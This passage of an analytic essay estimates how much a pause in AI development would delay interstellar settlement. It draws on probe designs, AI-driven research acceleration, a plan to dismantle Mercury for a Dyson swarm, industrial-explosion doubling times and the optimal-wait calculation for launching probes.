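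Hein and Baxter classify AI probes by what they do. An Explorer carries out a fixed science mission in a system that astronomers have already studied, and existing methods could run it. A Founder uses local resources on a large scale, such as to build a habitat for people, and is the type closest to a probe that settles a new system. In 2018 they expected an Explorer's software to fail almost completely in surroundings unlike the ones it was trained on. AI agents have since become much more adaptable, so the software available for an Explorer is probably closer to what a Founder would need, although no current model has been put in charge of a factory on an asteroid.

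Hein's *Artificial Intelligence Probes for Interstellar Exploration and Colonization* (2016) suggests that building from local materials might require human-level general intelligence. It estimates that the equipment to run such an AI would weigh about 260 tonnes in 2050 to 2060: 40 for the computer, 100 for solar cells, 100 for radiators, and 20 for everything else. The estimate assumes that a brain performs 10²⁰ operations per second. Bostrom's astronomical waste paper uses 10¹⁷, which would reduce the total to 260 kilograms if all the parts scale in proportion. The weight should also fall over time. According to the space blog Centauri Dreams, Hein and Baxter can imagine a payload of about one kilogram by 2090 if computing keeps improving at the same rate.

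Hein's estimate assumes a hundred-thousandfold improvement in computing by 2050. A pause that stopped training runs but let chips improve would not affect the estimate, while a halt that covered computing hardware would keep the onboard computer heavy for longer.

Nor does the on-board AI have to be ready at launch. Ellery points out that people could broadcast new designs to the probes and upgrade them from home. Radio travels at the speed of light and the probe doesn't, so the software can leave later and arrive at the same time. For a star *D* light years away, the programmers have an extra

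*D* × (1/*s* − 1) years.

A probe could launch before its AI was finished if its builders transmitted the software in time for its arrival. Because the signal would travel at light speed, they could keep working after launch for as long as the difference between the probe's travel time and the signal's. For a probe sent to the nearest star, 4.2 light years away, that would be nearly 38 years at a tenth of light speed, or 4.2 years at half of light speed. On a flight to the Andromeda galaxy, some 2.5 million light years away, they would have more than 600,000 years even if the probe travelled at 80% of light speed.

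A probe launched before its on-board AI was ready would have to carry a good receiver and a computer powerful enough to run software sent later, and people at home would have to stay interested enough to send it. This is a gamble, but a small probe would put little money at risk. If it worked, a ten-year delay in the on-board AI might not change the start date. Any AI that engineers need to design the engine and the replicator would still have to be ready before launch.

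### How much faster AI could make the research

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. They say human research effort grows by about 4% a year, while AI's grows at least 25-fold because of larger training runs, better algorithms and more computing power for running finished models. This growth has little effect on total research effort while AI does only a small part of the world's research. Once AI can do about as much research as all humans combined, total effort starts to grow at AI's rate. Even in their conservative scenario, in which training runs have stopped getting bigger, AI's research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over a decade.

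More research doesn't bring proportionately more progress, because researchers duplicate one another's work and make the easy discoveries first. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for both with a standard equation from growth economics:

rate of technological progress = *α* × *E*^*λ* × *A*^(−*β*).

Here *E* is research effort, *A* is the level of technology already reached, and *α* is a constant. With *λ* set at 0.75 and *β* at 2.4, doubling the effort raises the pace by about 68%, and progress gets steadily harder as technology advances. Under these values, research effort must grow about 600-fold over ten years to produce a century's worth of progress in that time. Ten-million-fold growth would produce more than 300 years' worth in the same decade.

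They acknowledge that research also needs laboratory equipment and experiments, some of which must be done one after another. To allow for this, they raise the required growth in research effort to 10,000-fold, and their conservative scenario is still a thousand times higher. They also expect AI to reuse old data, replace some experiments with simulations and learn much more from the rest. In a footnote, they try a harsher model in which the need to do experiments in sequence increasingly limits progress. Ten million times the research effort then makes progress only about 13 times as fast, and they concede that the case for a century of progress in a decade is no longer clear, especially if discoveries also get harder to make.

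If probe research sped up thirtyfold, in line with the average, a pause would delay the start of expansion by almost its full length. The pass-through would be 0.97, compared with 0.9 for the tenfold speed-up in the running example.

Measurements available in 2026 show a real speed-up, though mostly in research on AI itself. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was getting 3.1 workdays of effort from AI agents for every human workday. Researchers were running more experiments than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, though they also had more computing power. OpenAI published a follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), on 18 November. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents now complete 46% of research tasks that would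 take a person two to four hours. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks related to running finished models.

OpenAI warns against reading 3.1 agent-workdays as research going three or four times as fast. It expects the overall pace to rise less than such figures because the tasks hardest to automate, and the supply of computing power, become the limits. Over the last six months of its September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed a person to step in at least once. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares popular forecasts with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. Extrapolations from benchmarks put the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time at 33 times what OpenAI sees in its own work, and 41 times what Google sees.

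If Naam is right, AI that can design a starship is further off than many people think. People will then have done more of the work themselves before that AI arrives, with or without a pause. The later arrival doesn't reduce the pass-through, because a pause would still postpone it.

A small episode at OpenAI suggests where the computing power freed by a pause might go. In August the company restricted its new Astra models to more secure research systems. Over the following week the computing power for Astra-class work fell by a further 59%, but other AI models took up about 85% of what Astra had lost. A pause that covered every advanced model would push some of this capacity towards uses outside AI development, and might bring probe research forward a little.

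### What AI can't hurry

Economists who doubt that AI will soon transform growth tend to point to weak links. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) treat production as a set of tasks that can't easily replace one another. If machines did an infinite amount of every task but one, total output would still be finite, because the last task would limit it. They apply the same reasoning to research. When they project the automation of the broad American economy forward, growth rises to only 2.5% a year by 2075. If they assume instead that the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060.

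Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that nearly all the weak links must be removed before growth accelerates much. Bayesian Investor's blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects that Jones's fastest scenario has growth of only 13% by 2040. It predicts at least 30%, arguing that automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to imagine. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes the bottlenecks.

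Star travel is more vulnerable than the economy to slow progress in any one field. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer worries about slow experiments partly by saying that overall progress is an average, so a century's worth could come from mathematics, computing and biology even if particle physics stood still. This is fair for technology in general. But a probe with an excellent computer and no way to slow down can't settle anything, so its designers have to wait for the slowest of the fields they depend on. Even if a decade brought a century's worth of average progress, engines could easily be no better than before.

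Some of the slow work consists of tests that take calendar time. Electronics on a 42-year flight must last 42 years, and while engineers can age components artificially with heat and radiation, they can't be sure that they have reproduced everything decades in space would do. Watching a Freitas replicator make one copy would take 500 years. Watching one of Ellery's would take a few. A test flight to the nearest star at a tenth of light speed would take 42 years, and news of its arrival another four. (A test flight needn't delay the start date, though, because if the probe works then its launch *was* the start.)

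The effect on a pause depends on whether people can get on with the slow work in the meantime. Let *h* be the share of the research, by time at today's pace, that AI can't speed up, and let AI do the rest *k* times as fast. If people can work on every part during the pause in the usual proportions, then

pass-through = (1 − *h*) × (1 − 1/*k*).

If AI makes the work it can speed up 10 times faster (*k* = 10), the pass-through is 0.68 when a quarter of the work resists AI and 0.45 when half does. Even infinitely fast AI couldn't raise the pass-through above 1 − *h*, where *h* is the share of work that resists AI. In this model, such work helps the case for a pause, because a pause need not delay it.

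A pause does delay slow work that can begin only after AI has designed something. In the running example, AI finishes the design in 2045, or in 2054 after a ten-year pause during which human researchers save it one year of work. If the finished engine then needs a 30-year endurance test, the test ends in 2075 or 2084, so the delay is still nine years. But if the test is of something engineers could already build in 2035, such as a new shielding material, it can start then and end in 2065 with or without the pause. The design is complete by 2065 in either case, so the pause adds no delay at this stage.

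Engineers could start many useful tests now, such as firing dust at samples, exposing circuits to radiation and leaving machinery running for decades. Voyager 1 has already tested 1970s electronics over decades in space. But a particular fusion engine or replicator can't be tested until it is built. These two machines are probably the hardest parts of the probe and the ones AI would help with most, so much of the slowest testing would probably come after advanced AI, and delaying AI would delay that testing too.

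Jones and Tonetti's own model contains a similar reversal. Growth explodes only when machines take over the last weak links. Before that point, better AI adds little and a pause does little harm. But a pause that delays automation of the last link by ten years also delays the explosion, and the slow progress of the many earlier years offsets almost none of that loss.

### A launch without further AI progress

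Few people have tried to estimate when, if ever, people could launch a settling probe if AI never improved beyond its 2026 level. Hein and Baxter cite estimates that the first interstellar probe will leave around the middle of this century, about when they expect human-level AI, but a first probe would most likely fly past its target. Ellery says "imminent" but gives no year. Armstrong and Sandberg come closest to a date with "few millennia", which they meant as a safe assumption for technologies that include AI. Their figure is probably too pessimistic about AI, which has advanced a lot since 2013.

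There are also reasons to think that a society that stopped improving its AI would never launch a probe. No machine has yet made a complete copy of itself from raw rock, and no one knows how to build the smallest replicator that Armstrong and Sandberg mention, a molecular assembler lighter than a bacterium. More generally, star travel may look feasible mainly because nobody has seriously tried it, since plans on paper leave out most of what goes wrong. The society might also run out of money or interest long before the probe was ready.

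The conservative designs, however, rely on physics that people already understand, and there are many alternatives. A heavy replicator could do the job of a light one, and a slower probe could be used if a fast one proved too hard to stop. Existing AI probably exceeds the "basic AI" that Freitas needed in reasoning, though perhaps not in robotics. If AI stays as it is, a launch between 2200 and 2500 seems a fair central guess, with a smaller chance that it takes thousands of years and perhaps one chance in five that it never happens. These figures are based on little more than the considerations above.

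The date when people could launch without better AI limits how long a pause could delay the launch. If they could launch in 2335 without better AI and in 2065 with it, even a permanent ban would delay the launch by at most 270 years, unless it also slowed other research. The table gives the maximum delay for several amounts of remaining research. It assumes that better AI would arrive in 2035 and do the research ten times as fast, and it leaves out construction time.

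| Research left in 2035, at the pace of existing AI | Ready without better AI | Ready with better AI from 2035 | Longest delay any pause could cause | Delay from a ten-year pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2040 | Mid-2035 | 4.5 years | 4.5 years |
| 100 years | 2135 | 2045 | 90 years | 9 years |
| 300 years | 2335 | 2065 | 270 years | 9 years |
| 2,000 years | 4035 | 2235 | 1,800 years | 9 years |
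| Impossible without better AI | Never | Unknown | No limit | 10 years |

For a ten-year pause, the ceiling affects the delay only in the top row, where people would finish the probe before the pause ended. Hardly anyone expects that to happen. In the three rows below, the delay is nine years no matter how much research is left.

A 500-year ban on AI development would delay expansion by 90 years if people had a century of research left, 270 years if they had three centuries, and 450 years if they had two millennia. If they could never do it without better AI, the delay would be the full 500 years. Someone who thinks that only a superintelligence could build a starship should therefore worry more about a pause that never ends. But if no intelligence could build one, there is no astronomical waste to worry about, because the stars would be out of reach with or without AI.

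## Energy, materials and factories before the first launch

Once engineers have designed a probe, they still have to build it, along with a launcher and a power supply. The running example allows 31 years for this, a figure from Armstrong and Sandberg, who worked out how to dismantle Mercury and build a Dyson swarm with enough power to send probes to every galaxy within reach. A single probe to a nearby star needs far less power, so it could leave long before the swarm was complete.

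### Taking Mercury apart

The plan starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels power mining machines and mass drivers, which are electromagnetic tracks that launch rock off the planet. Factories in space turn the rock into solar collectors, which beam power back to Mercury to launch more rock.

Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the sunlight falling on the collectors becomes usable power and that a tenth of this power goes into lifting material off Mercury. The rest breaks chemical bonds, runs the factories or is wasted. They also assume that half of Mercury's material is suitable for collectors, and that it takes five years to turn each load of rock into collectors and move them into orbit. On these assumptions, dismantling the whole planet takes 31 years and 85 days, and most of the mass leaves in the last four years.

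A rough calculation shows why the swarm grows so fast. At Mercury's distance from the Sun, a square kilometre of collector supplies about three gigawatts of usable power, of which 300 megawatts goes to lifting rock. Lifting a kilogram takes about nine megajoules, and each square metre of the finished swarm contains 3.9 kilograms of material. In five years, one square kilometre of collector can therefore lift enough rock to make about 670 more. The full swarm covers 4.2 × 10¹⁶ square kilometres. Starting from one square kilometre and growing about 670-fold every five years, the collectors would reach that area within six cycles, or 30 years.

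More generally,

build time ≈ *τ* × ln(*A* / *A*₀) / ln(*gτ*),

where *τ* is the length of a cycle in years, *A*₀ and *A* are the starting and final areas, and *g* is the area of new collector that each square kilometre can supply per year (about 135 square kilometres). The formula treats all the collectors from one cycle as arriving together, so its answers could be off by several years or more. It is still good enough to show which assumptions matter.

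| Change to the plan | New area per cycle from each km² | Build time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 670 km² | 29 years |
| Start with 100 km² of panels | 670 km² | 26 years |
| Collectors half as efficient | 340 km² | 33 years |
| Ten times the energy to lift each kilogram | 67 km² | 45 years |
| Ten-year cycle | 1,300 km² | 53 years |
| One-year cycle | 135 km² | 8 years |

Halving the efficiency adds less than four years to the build time, while doubling the cycle time adds 24. The build time is proportional to the cycle time but depends only logarithmically on the areas and the efficiency. It therefore depends mostly on how quickly machines can turn rock into working machinery. Armstrong and Sandberg similarly write that the details are "not all that important" as long as the feedback loop works.

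The loop is also the most demanding part of the plan, because collector area must double about 55 times in 31 years, or once every seven months on average. No industry has grown that fast for so long.

### Getting power in and heat out

One objection to the plan is that it breaks the laws of thermodynamics. Mirrors and lenses can't make a target hotter than the light source. At best, they could light Mercury as if the Sun's surface surrounded it, which would deliver about 5 × 10²¹ watts. The plan needs roughly 30 times that power during the last four years.

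Sandberg has replied that the plan's collectors turn sunlight into electricity instead of heating Mercury with mirrors. They can send the power as microwaves, which antennas at the other end turn back into electricity. Each conversion wastes some energy, but he is right that the limit on focused sunlight doesn't apply to electric power. A welding arc powered by solar panels can be hotter than the Sun's surface.

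Getting rid of the waste heat is a more serious problem. Lifting all of Mercury takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, and the plan assumes that the machines use nine times as much energy on everything else. If all of that energy became heat on Mercury, mostly within four years, the surface would have to reach about 13,000 °C to radiate it away, which would vaporise the machinery. Radiators at a more manageable temperature of about 700 °C would need roughly 30,000 times Mercury's surface area. If only the planet's surface radiated heat at that temperature, the job would take more than 100,000 years.

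This is a worst case, because some of the processing would happen in space and better machines would waste less. But 31 years looks too short to dismantle a planet unless engineers find a very good way to cool it. Sandberg accepts that removing the heat is not trivial and could slow concentrated mining.

Sandberg now prefers a design that leaves Mercury intact and uses thin foil collectors. The pressure of sunlight holds them in place, so they need much less material. An iron film a thousandth of a millimetre thick, with the area of the full swarm, would have about a third of the mass of Ceres, the largest asteroid. Miners could also spread the work over many asteroids, which would make each site easier to cool. Sandberg says his main difficulty is now planning how many of each machine to build at each moment.

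### One probe or billions

Once the swarm is complete, the launches take little time. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that probes could reach 116 million galaxies at half the speed of light, 762 million at 80% and 4.1 billion at 99%. The table shows how long the swarm would take to power launches to all of them if half of its power ended up in the probes.

| Probe | Speed (share of light speed) | Probes sent | Time with 30-gram replicators | Time with 500-tonne replicators |
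|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket, 35 tonnes | 50% | 231 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion rocket, 15 tonnes | 80% | 1.5 billion | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter rocket, 5 kg | 99% | 165 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
| No braking rocket, 1 kg | 99% | 165 billion | 24 minutes | 754 years |

(The masses are for probes carrying the small replicator. A probe without a braking rocket suits only the most distant galaxies, because the expansion of space would slow it down on the way.)

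The six hours in the title of "Eternity in Six Hours" is the figure for fusion. Aiming for galaxy clusters and spreading out from there could cut the energy needed by a further factor of a hundred or a thousand.

A more cautious civilisation might take thousands of years to launch its probes. If it wanted heavy shielding and many spares, it might send a trillion 50-tonne probes at 90% of light speed, which would take all of the swarm's power for about three years. Few civilisations would want to switch everything else off for that long, but they could launch the same probes over about 3,000 years with a thousandth of the power. This programme could still begin as early as one that took six hours.

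The first launch needs far less energy. The International Energy Agency's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* puts world electricity use in 2025 at 28,600 terawatt-hours. The next table uses that figure as a measure. It assumes that the launcher wastes half its energy and that a fission rocket does the braking.

| Launch | World electricity use needed | Flight to the nearest star |
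|---|---|---|
| 100 kg at 10% of light speed, landing 8 kg | 8 hours | 42 years |
| 640 tonnes at 1%, landing a 500-tonne replicator | 3 weeks | 420 years |
| 35 tonnes at 50%, landing 30 grams | 9.5 years | 8 years |
| 6,300 tonnes at 10%, landing a 500-tonne replicator | 55 years | 42 years |
| All 231 million fission probes at 50% | 2.2 billion years | Not applicable |

Today's power stations produce enough energy to send a replicator that weighs a few kilograms, if engineers can make one. Even the 500-tonne version needs only three weeks of their output if the flight can take four centuries. Raw materials aren't much of an obstacle either. A 35-tonne fission probe would need the uranium-235 from about 4,600 tonnes of natural uranium, and the world's mines produce roughly ten times that much every year.

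The launcher is harder to build. Accelerating at a hundred times Earth's gravity, a probe takes eight and a half hours to reach a tenth of light speed and covers about three times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. An electromagnetic launcher would have to be that long, and it would use about as much power as the whole world does now. Lasers pushing a sail wouldn't need a track, but they would need enormous optics and at least as much power. Both would require a lot of industry in space, though much less than a Dyson swarm.

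The Mercury plan would supply enough power for a first launch long before it was complete. After two cycles, or about ten years, about 450,000 square kilometres of collectors would produce more than 400 times the power of today's world electricity supply. In eight days, they could supply enough energy to launch the 35-tonne probe. Waste heat would not yet be a problem, since it would average only about 16 watts per square metre of Mercury's surface.

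Ten years is therefore a better estimate than 31 for the construction time before the first launch, if the machines work as planned. In the running example, the first probe would leave in 2055 instead of 2076. Its target would probably be nearby. Armstrong and Sandberg warn that dust in the Milky Way may rule out launching at other galaxies directly from the Sun. In that case, other probes would have to build staging points outside the dusty regions before the intergalactic fleets could leave.

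### How fast factories could build factories

The Mercury plan assumes that machines do all the work. The human workforce can't double every seven months, and at present every new factory needs people to run it. If AI and robots could do everything that workers do, factories could make more factories without waiting for new workers to grow up and be trained. MacAskill and Moorhouse call the result an industrial explosion.

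By one estimate, industrial output could then double every few years or even every few months. In the simplest example, an automated factory can build a copy of itself in two years. If three quarters of the factories are making more factories, the total doubles about every two and a half years. Building a factory that fast is ambitious but possible. A complex plant usually takes one to three years, and Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in ten months.

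Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, expect AI to expand industry in three stages. AI first directs human workers, perhaps through cameras and earpieces, and makes them much more productive. They estimate a gain of about tenfold from better workers, better-run firms and more people moving into manual jobs. Robots then take over the physical work and begin to build more robots. In the last stage, molecule-sized machines do the building.

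For the second stage, they calculate the initial doubling time in two ways. American manufacturing's annual output is worth about half as much as its buildings and equipment, so if all of that output were new equipment, the stock would double in about two years. Better management by AI might shorten that to one. In the second calculation, a robot that costs $100,000 and works day and night could do about $240,000 worth of manual labour a year, enough to pay for another robot in five months. Including the cost of new factories, and of building them quickly, lengthens this to about a year. In one passage of their appendix they give "a few years" instead, and they describe the piece as a rough research note. The world's stock of robots took six years to double the last time it did so.

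Growth would then speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Davidson and Hadshar think the number of robots would have to double between one and five times before the growth rate itself doubled. If it took three doublings, the first three would take three years, the next three 18 months and the three after that nine months. If this pattern continued, all the doublings together would take less than six years. They think doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks, because fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. This shows that fast copying is physically possible, but not that factories could copy themselves that fast while also making things like rocket engines.

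Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses better data, the US government's 2017 tables of what each of 402 industries buys from all the others. Binder calculates the fastest the whole system could expand if robots did the work and all the surplus went into growth. Output would double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. If half the output went to people instead, output would double every 20 months. The calculation doesn't need any new technology.

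Growth would be slower in the first years because today's economy has few robots and few of the machine tools that make them. In Binder's model, electricity generation doubles in about four years, then doubles again in another two.

Most of these estimates fall between 1 and 2.5 years, but they are less independent than they look because they all assume that AI can run robots well enough to replace workers throughout industry, and they all extrapolate from factories on Earth, which have air, roads and nearby suppliers. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviews nine objections to very fast growth and concludes that such growth is plausible but that high confidence in it is unwarranted, partly because of physical bottlenecks.

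Expanding from one square kilometre of collectors on Mercury to 450,000 takes about 19 doublings. That would take ten years at the plan's pace, 19 years at one doubling a year, and 47 years at one doubling every two and a half years. An estimate of 10 to 50 years of building before the first launch therefore seems reasonable, if the robots work.

### What holds up building today

Growth today is far slower. The IEA expects electricity demand to rise by 3.6% in 2026. At that rate, demand would double in about 20 years and take nearly nine centuries to match the output of a Dyson swarm.

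AI's own data centres are a fairer comparison, since they have more money behind them than almost any other construction programme. They used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. In its annual outlook, published in November 2026, the agency expects them to use about 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 (reported in Kitson (2026), *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*). Even with that much funding, their electricity use would take almost five years to double.

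Money can't quickly remove the obstacles. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026), which covers the same outlook, reports that developers are planning 93 large AI sites with a combined capacity of about 50 gigawatts, and identifies power grids as the main bottleneck, ahead of chips. Projects totalling more than 2,500 gigawatts are waiting for grid connections worldwide, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. Chips are also in short supply. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists memory and advanced packaging (the step that joins several chips into one unit) among the bottlenecks, along with gas turbines, transformers and transmission lines. Some developers are building gas plants on site to avoid waiting for the grid, but turbines are hard to get too. Orders for data centres rose by 70% in 2025, according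 to Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*.

Robots would help with some of this by staffing a transformer factory around the clock or stringing cable at night, but they couldn't make a planning authority decide faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue, however, that a country willing to skip permits would soon have most of the world's industry.

Supplying a hundred times today's energy from solar power would take about 20 billion tonnes of copper, three times the world's known and estimated resources. But the Earth's crust contains thousands of times more than that at lower concentrations, and engineers could replace copper in many uses. Binder points out that mining makes up only about 1% of output, so even a steep rise in its costs wouldn't slow growth much. Cheap oil, however, would run out after the economy had grown severalfold. Replacing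 fossil fuels with solar and nuclear power would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years.

Getting heavy equipment to Mercury would also be difficult. NASA's MESSENGER, the first spacecraft to orbit the planet, weighed about a tonne at launch in 2004 and took six and a half years to arrive. One square kilometre of the swarm's collectors would weigh 3,900 tonnes on average, as much as nine International Space Stations, so the builders would have to send a small factory and make most of the panels on Mercury. Starting on the Moon or an asteroid might be easier, though the sunlight there is weaker.

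### What people could build during a pause

Most of the work that causes these delays could continue during an AI pause, including extending power grids, building bigger rockets and testing short electromagnetic launchers. Armstrong and Sandberg think a major government could already set up a small mining operation on Mercury and a factory in orbit to make collectors, though at great cost. A pause might free some transformers and turbines for other projects. It could also reduce investment in power, but data centres will use only about 3% of the world's electricity in 2030, so the effect would probably be small.

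The feedback loop makes the plan fast, but it can't start until AI provides much better automation. If every new mine and factory on Mercury needed human operators, or even engineers on Earth to deal with each breakdown, growth would stop when there were no more people to do this work.

If construction begins only after AI has finished the design, a delay in the research delays the end of construction by the same amount, whether construction takes ten years or 31. A pause that delays the research by ten years moves the first probe's launch from 2055 to 2065 and the swarm's completion from 2076 to 2086.

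People could use the pause to shorten construction by giving the machines a head start, but this is hard. By the formula above, starting with 100 square kilometres of collectors on Mercury instead of one would save three and a half years. Saving the full ten years would take about 450,000 square kilometres, the size of Sweden. The head start also counts only if people wouldn't have built the collectors by the same stage without the pause.

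A pause in AI development could delay factories by less than its own length if they are also waiting for something the pause doesn't slow. For example, if factories could have opened in 2045 but need a power line that won't be ready until 2050, a ten-year pause moves their opening from 2050 to 2055, a delay of only five years. Such cases are most likely in the first few years after AI arrives, when builders still depend on the ordinary grid and permits, which a factory on Mercury wouldn't need.

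A pause would cause the least delay if it began when AI could already do most physical work. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers could move to that task from the other 19, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. A cap on training would leave the machines doing those 19 tasks in use, but a hold on deployment might keep them out of factories. If industry grew twentyfold during a ten-year pause, more advanced AI would start with an industrial base just over four doublings larger. At one doubling a year, that would save more than four years of construction and cut the delay from ten years to a little under six. But today's robots are still learning to fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, so a pause that began now would recover much less of the lost time.

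## Why the earliest possible launch may not be the best one

In the running example, the builders could launch their first probe in 2055. But if probes are still improving quickly, a better one launched in 2065 might overtake it and settle the star first, so the early launch would have gained nothing. In a 1944 short story by A. E. van Vogt, travellers spend 500 years flying to Alpha Centauri and find it already settled by people who left Earth after them.

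### The wait calculation

Someone who always expects a faster ship next year will never leave. Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, showed that steady progress nevertheless allows a best time to go. Suppose a ship leaving today would take *τ*₀ years to reach its target, and that speeds double every *h* years. A ship that leaves after *t* years then arrives

*t* + *τ*₀ × 2^(−*t*/*h*)

years from now. At first, each year of waiting saves more than a year of flight, and later it saves less. The total is lowest at

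best wait = (*h* / ln 2) × ln(*τ*₀ × ln 2 / *h*),

or at zero if this is negative. The flight then takes *h* / ln 2 years, which is about 1.44 times the doubling time. The crew should therefore leave as soon as the flight would take less than 1.44 doubling times.

Kennedy's example, as Centauri Dreams describes it, is a trip to Barnard's Star, six light years away. It starts from a ship that travels at 150 kilometres per second, about nine times as fast as Voyager 1, and assumes that speeds double every century. A ship that left now would take 12,000 years. The formula gives a wait of 638 years and a flight of 144, so the ship would arrive 782 years from now. (Kennedy's own figures, quoted in Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020), are 635 and 145.) The exact launch date matters little. Leaving a century too early would delay arrival by 44 years, and leaving a century too late would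 delay it by 28.

The doubling time matters much more. Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, finds that top speeds doubled every 15 years from an 1804 steam locomotive to Voyager 1. At that pace, the crew bound for Barnard's Star should wait 137 years and then fly for 22. Heller also accounts for the light-speed limit and calculates that a probe to Alpha Centauri should leave as soon as it can travel at about 20% of light speed, which would be in 2191 on the historical trend.

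This trend is shaky. Heller dates Voyager 1's speed to 2015, but the craft got its last gravity assist in 1980, and nothing has left the Solar System faster since. Heller also acknowledges that speeds tend to jump when a new technology appears.

Kennedy thought it unlikely that any single discovery would improve travel enough to justify waiting for it. Advanced AI would differ from a new engine because it might speed up most kinds of research at once. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect it to produce a century of progress in under ten years. If it did, and engines improved at the average rate, Kennedy's doubling time would fall from 100 years to ten or less.

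Waiting also works only if somebody keeps building ships. A reader of Centauri Dreams compared the problem to buying a computer. Next year's model will be faster, but if everyone waited for it, there would be no sales to fund faster computers.

### Speed matters more for distant targets

Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, compares two ships bound for the same place, *L* light years away. One leaves now at speed *v*₁ and the other leaves later at a higher speed *v*₂, both measured as fractions of light speed. The later ship arrives first if its delay is shorter than

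*L* × (1/*v*₁ − 1/*v*₂) years.

The table applies this to three targets, ignoring the expansion of space.

| Target | Distance in light years | Longest wait worth accepting to go at 80% of light speed instead of 50% | Longest wait worth accepting to go at 99% instead of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest star | 4.2 | 3 years | 1 year |
| Centre of the Milky Way | 26,000 | 20,000 years | 6,000 years |
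| Andromeda galaxy | 2.5 million | 1.9 million years | 600,000 years |

The farther away the destination, the longer it can make sense to delay a launch in order to build a faster probe. The delay should be very short for a trip to the nearest star, but a probe to Andromeda could be delayed for longer than our species has existed and still arrive sooner than one launched today.

A slow probe never reaches more distant galaxies, because the expansion of space carries them away and slows the probe as it coasts. The next table adds distances to Armstrong and Sandberg's galaxy counts, which are based on a single launch.

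| Launch speed (share of light speed) | Greatest distance, as measured today | Galaxies within reach |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.0 billion light years | 116 million |
| 80% | 7.6 billion light years | 762 million |
| 99% | 13.3 billion light years | 4.13 billion |

The number of reachable galaxies grows with the cube of the distance that can be travelled. Increasing the speed of travel from 80% to 99% of light speed therefore multiplies the number of reachable galaxies by about 5.4, a gain of almost 3.4 billion.

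Waiting decades would lose very few galaxies by comparison. Armstrong's blog post *To reduce astronomical waste* estimates that slightly more than one galaxy slips out of reach each year, and concludes that even a million years of research would be worthwhile for an extra 0.1% of speed, except for reaching the closest galaxies. The reach figures support this, since an extra 0.1% would bring in more than 20 million galaxies for a probe that can already travel at 99% of light speed, while a million-year wait would lose about one million.

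But a slow probe can also go farther by stopping on the way. Armstrong calculated for *Space races* that a probe launched at half the speed of light gets 86% farther if it stops every billion years to refuel and sets off again at full speed. It then reaches about as many galaxies as a probe that flies at 80% of the speed of light without stopping.

If a probe stops very often, its reach is proportional to its speed. At 80% of light speed, it covers 80% of the distance to the edge of the affectable universe, the region that a light-speed signal sent from here today could eventually reach. Going from 80% to 99% then multiplies the number of galaxies it can reach by 1.9 instead of 5.4. The factor of 5.4 therefore overstates the benefit of better engines, although the gain is still nearly three billion galaxies.

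An early launch also does not rule out a later, faster one. If a civilisation sends a fleet at 80% of light speed and another a century later at 99%, the second overtakes the first after about 420 light years. The first fleet may waste materials, but if the probes are small replicators, a Dyson swarm could supply the launch energy in hours. A civilisation could reasonably send slow probes to the nearest stars while it worked on better ones for the rest.

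### Settling nearby stars first

Sandberg goes further, arguing that early, slow probes can make later ones faster. He considers groups that want to settle as much of the universe as possible, as fast as possible. He assumes they have reached technological maturity, meaning they have developed nearly all physically possible useful technologies. They can automate anything that happens in nature, turn matter into energy without loss, aim accurately at distant galaxies and build self-copying probes. He also assumes that nobody would gain by seizing a claimed star system, because its owners could destroy the resources first.

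Under these conditions, a group can make its probes faster by using more matter to push them. If it turns a fraction *f* of its matter into probes and uses the rest to push them, the probes leave at √(1 − *f*²) of light speed. Using half the matter for probes gives 87% of light speed, and using a tenth gives 99.5%.

In Sandberg's example, two groups race to a target 200 light years away. The first has 80% of the Solar System's resources, leaves at once at 83% of light speed and arrives after 240 years. The second can reach only 55% of light speed, so a direct trip would take it 361 years. If it first settles nearby systems and then pools their resources for one fast trip, it can arrive after 214 years and win. To win, it has to gather resources for at least seven years but no more than 40, because after that the first group is too far ahead.

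This win is fragile because the calculation leaves out the time needed to turn a newly reached system into usable power. Sandberg notes that a long delay at this stage could defeat the strategy, and cites his earlier estimate with Armstrong of about 40 years. If that delay applied here, the second group would arrive after 254 years and lose, but 40 years would make no difference in a race across millions of light years.

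Sandberg recommends gathering nearby resources before launching, even if there are no competitors. Extra resources eventually stop helping, partly because the thin gas between the stars heats a fast probe. By his estimate, a cube one metre across would reach the melting point of iron at about 99.7% of light speed, though a needle-shaped probe could go faster.

Only the long-distance fleets wait under this strategy. The first settling probes still leave for nearby stars as early as possible, so the start date of expansion doesn't change. The fleets depend on what those probes build, so if an AI pause delays the first launch by nine years, the fleets will probably leave nine years late too.

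### Waiting for a colder universe

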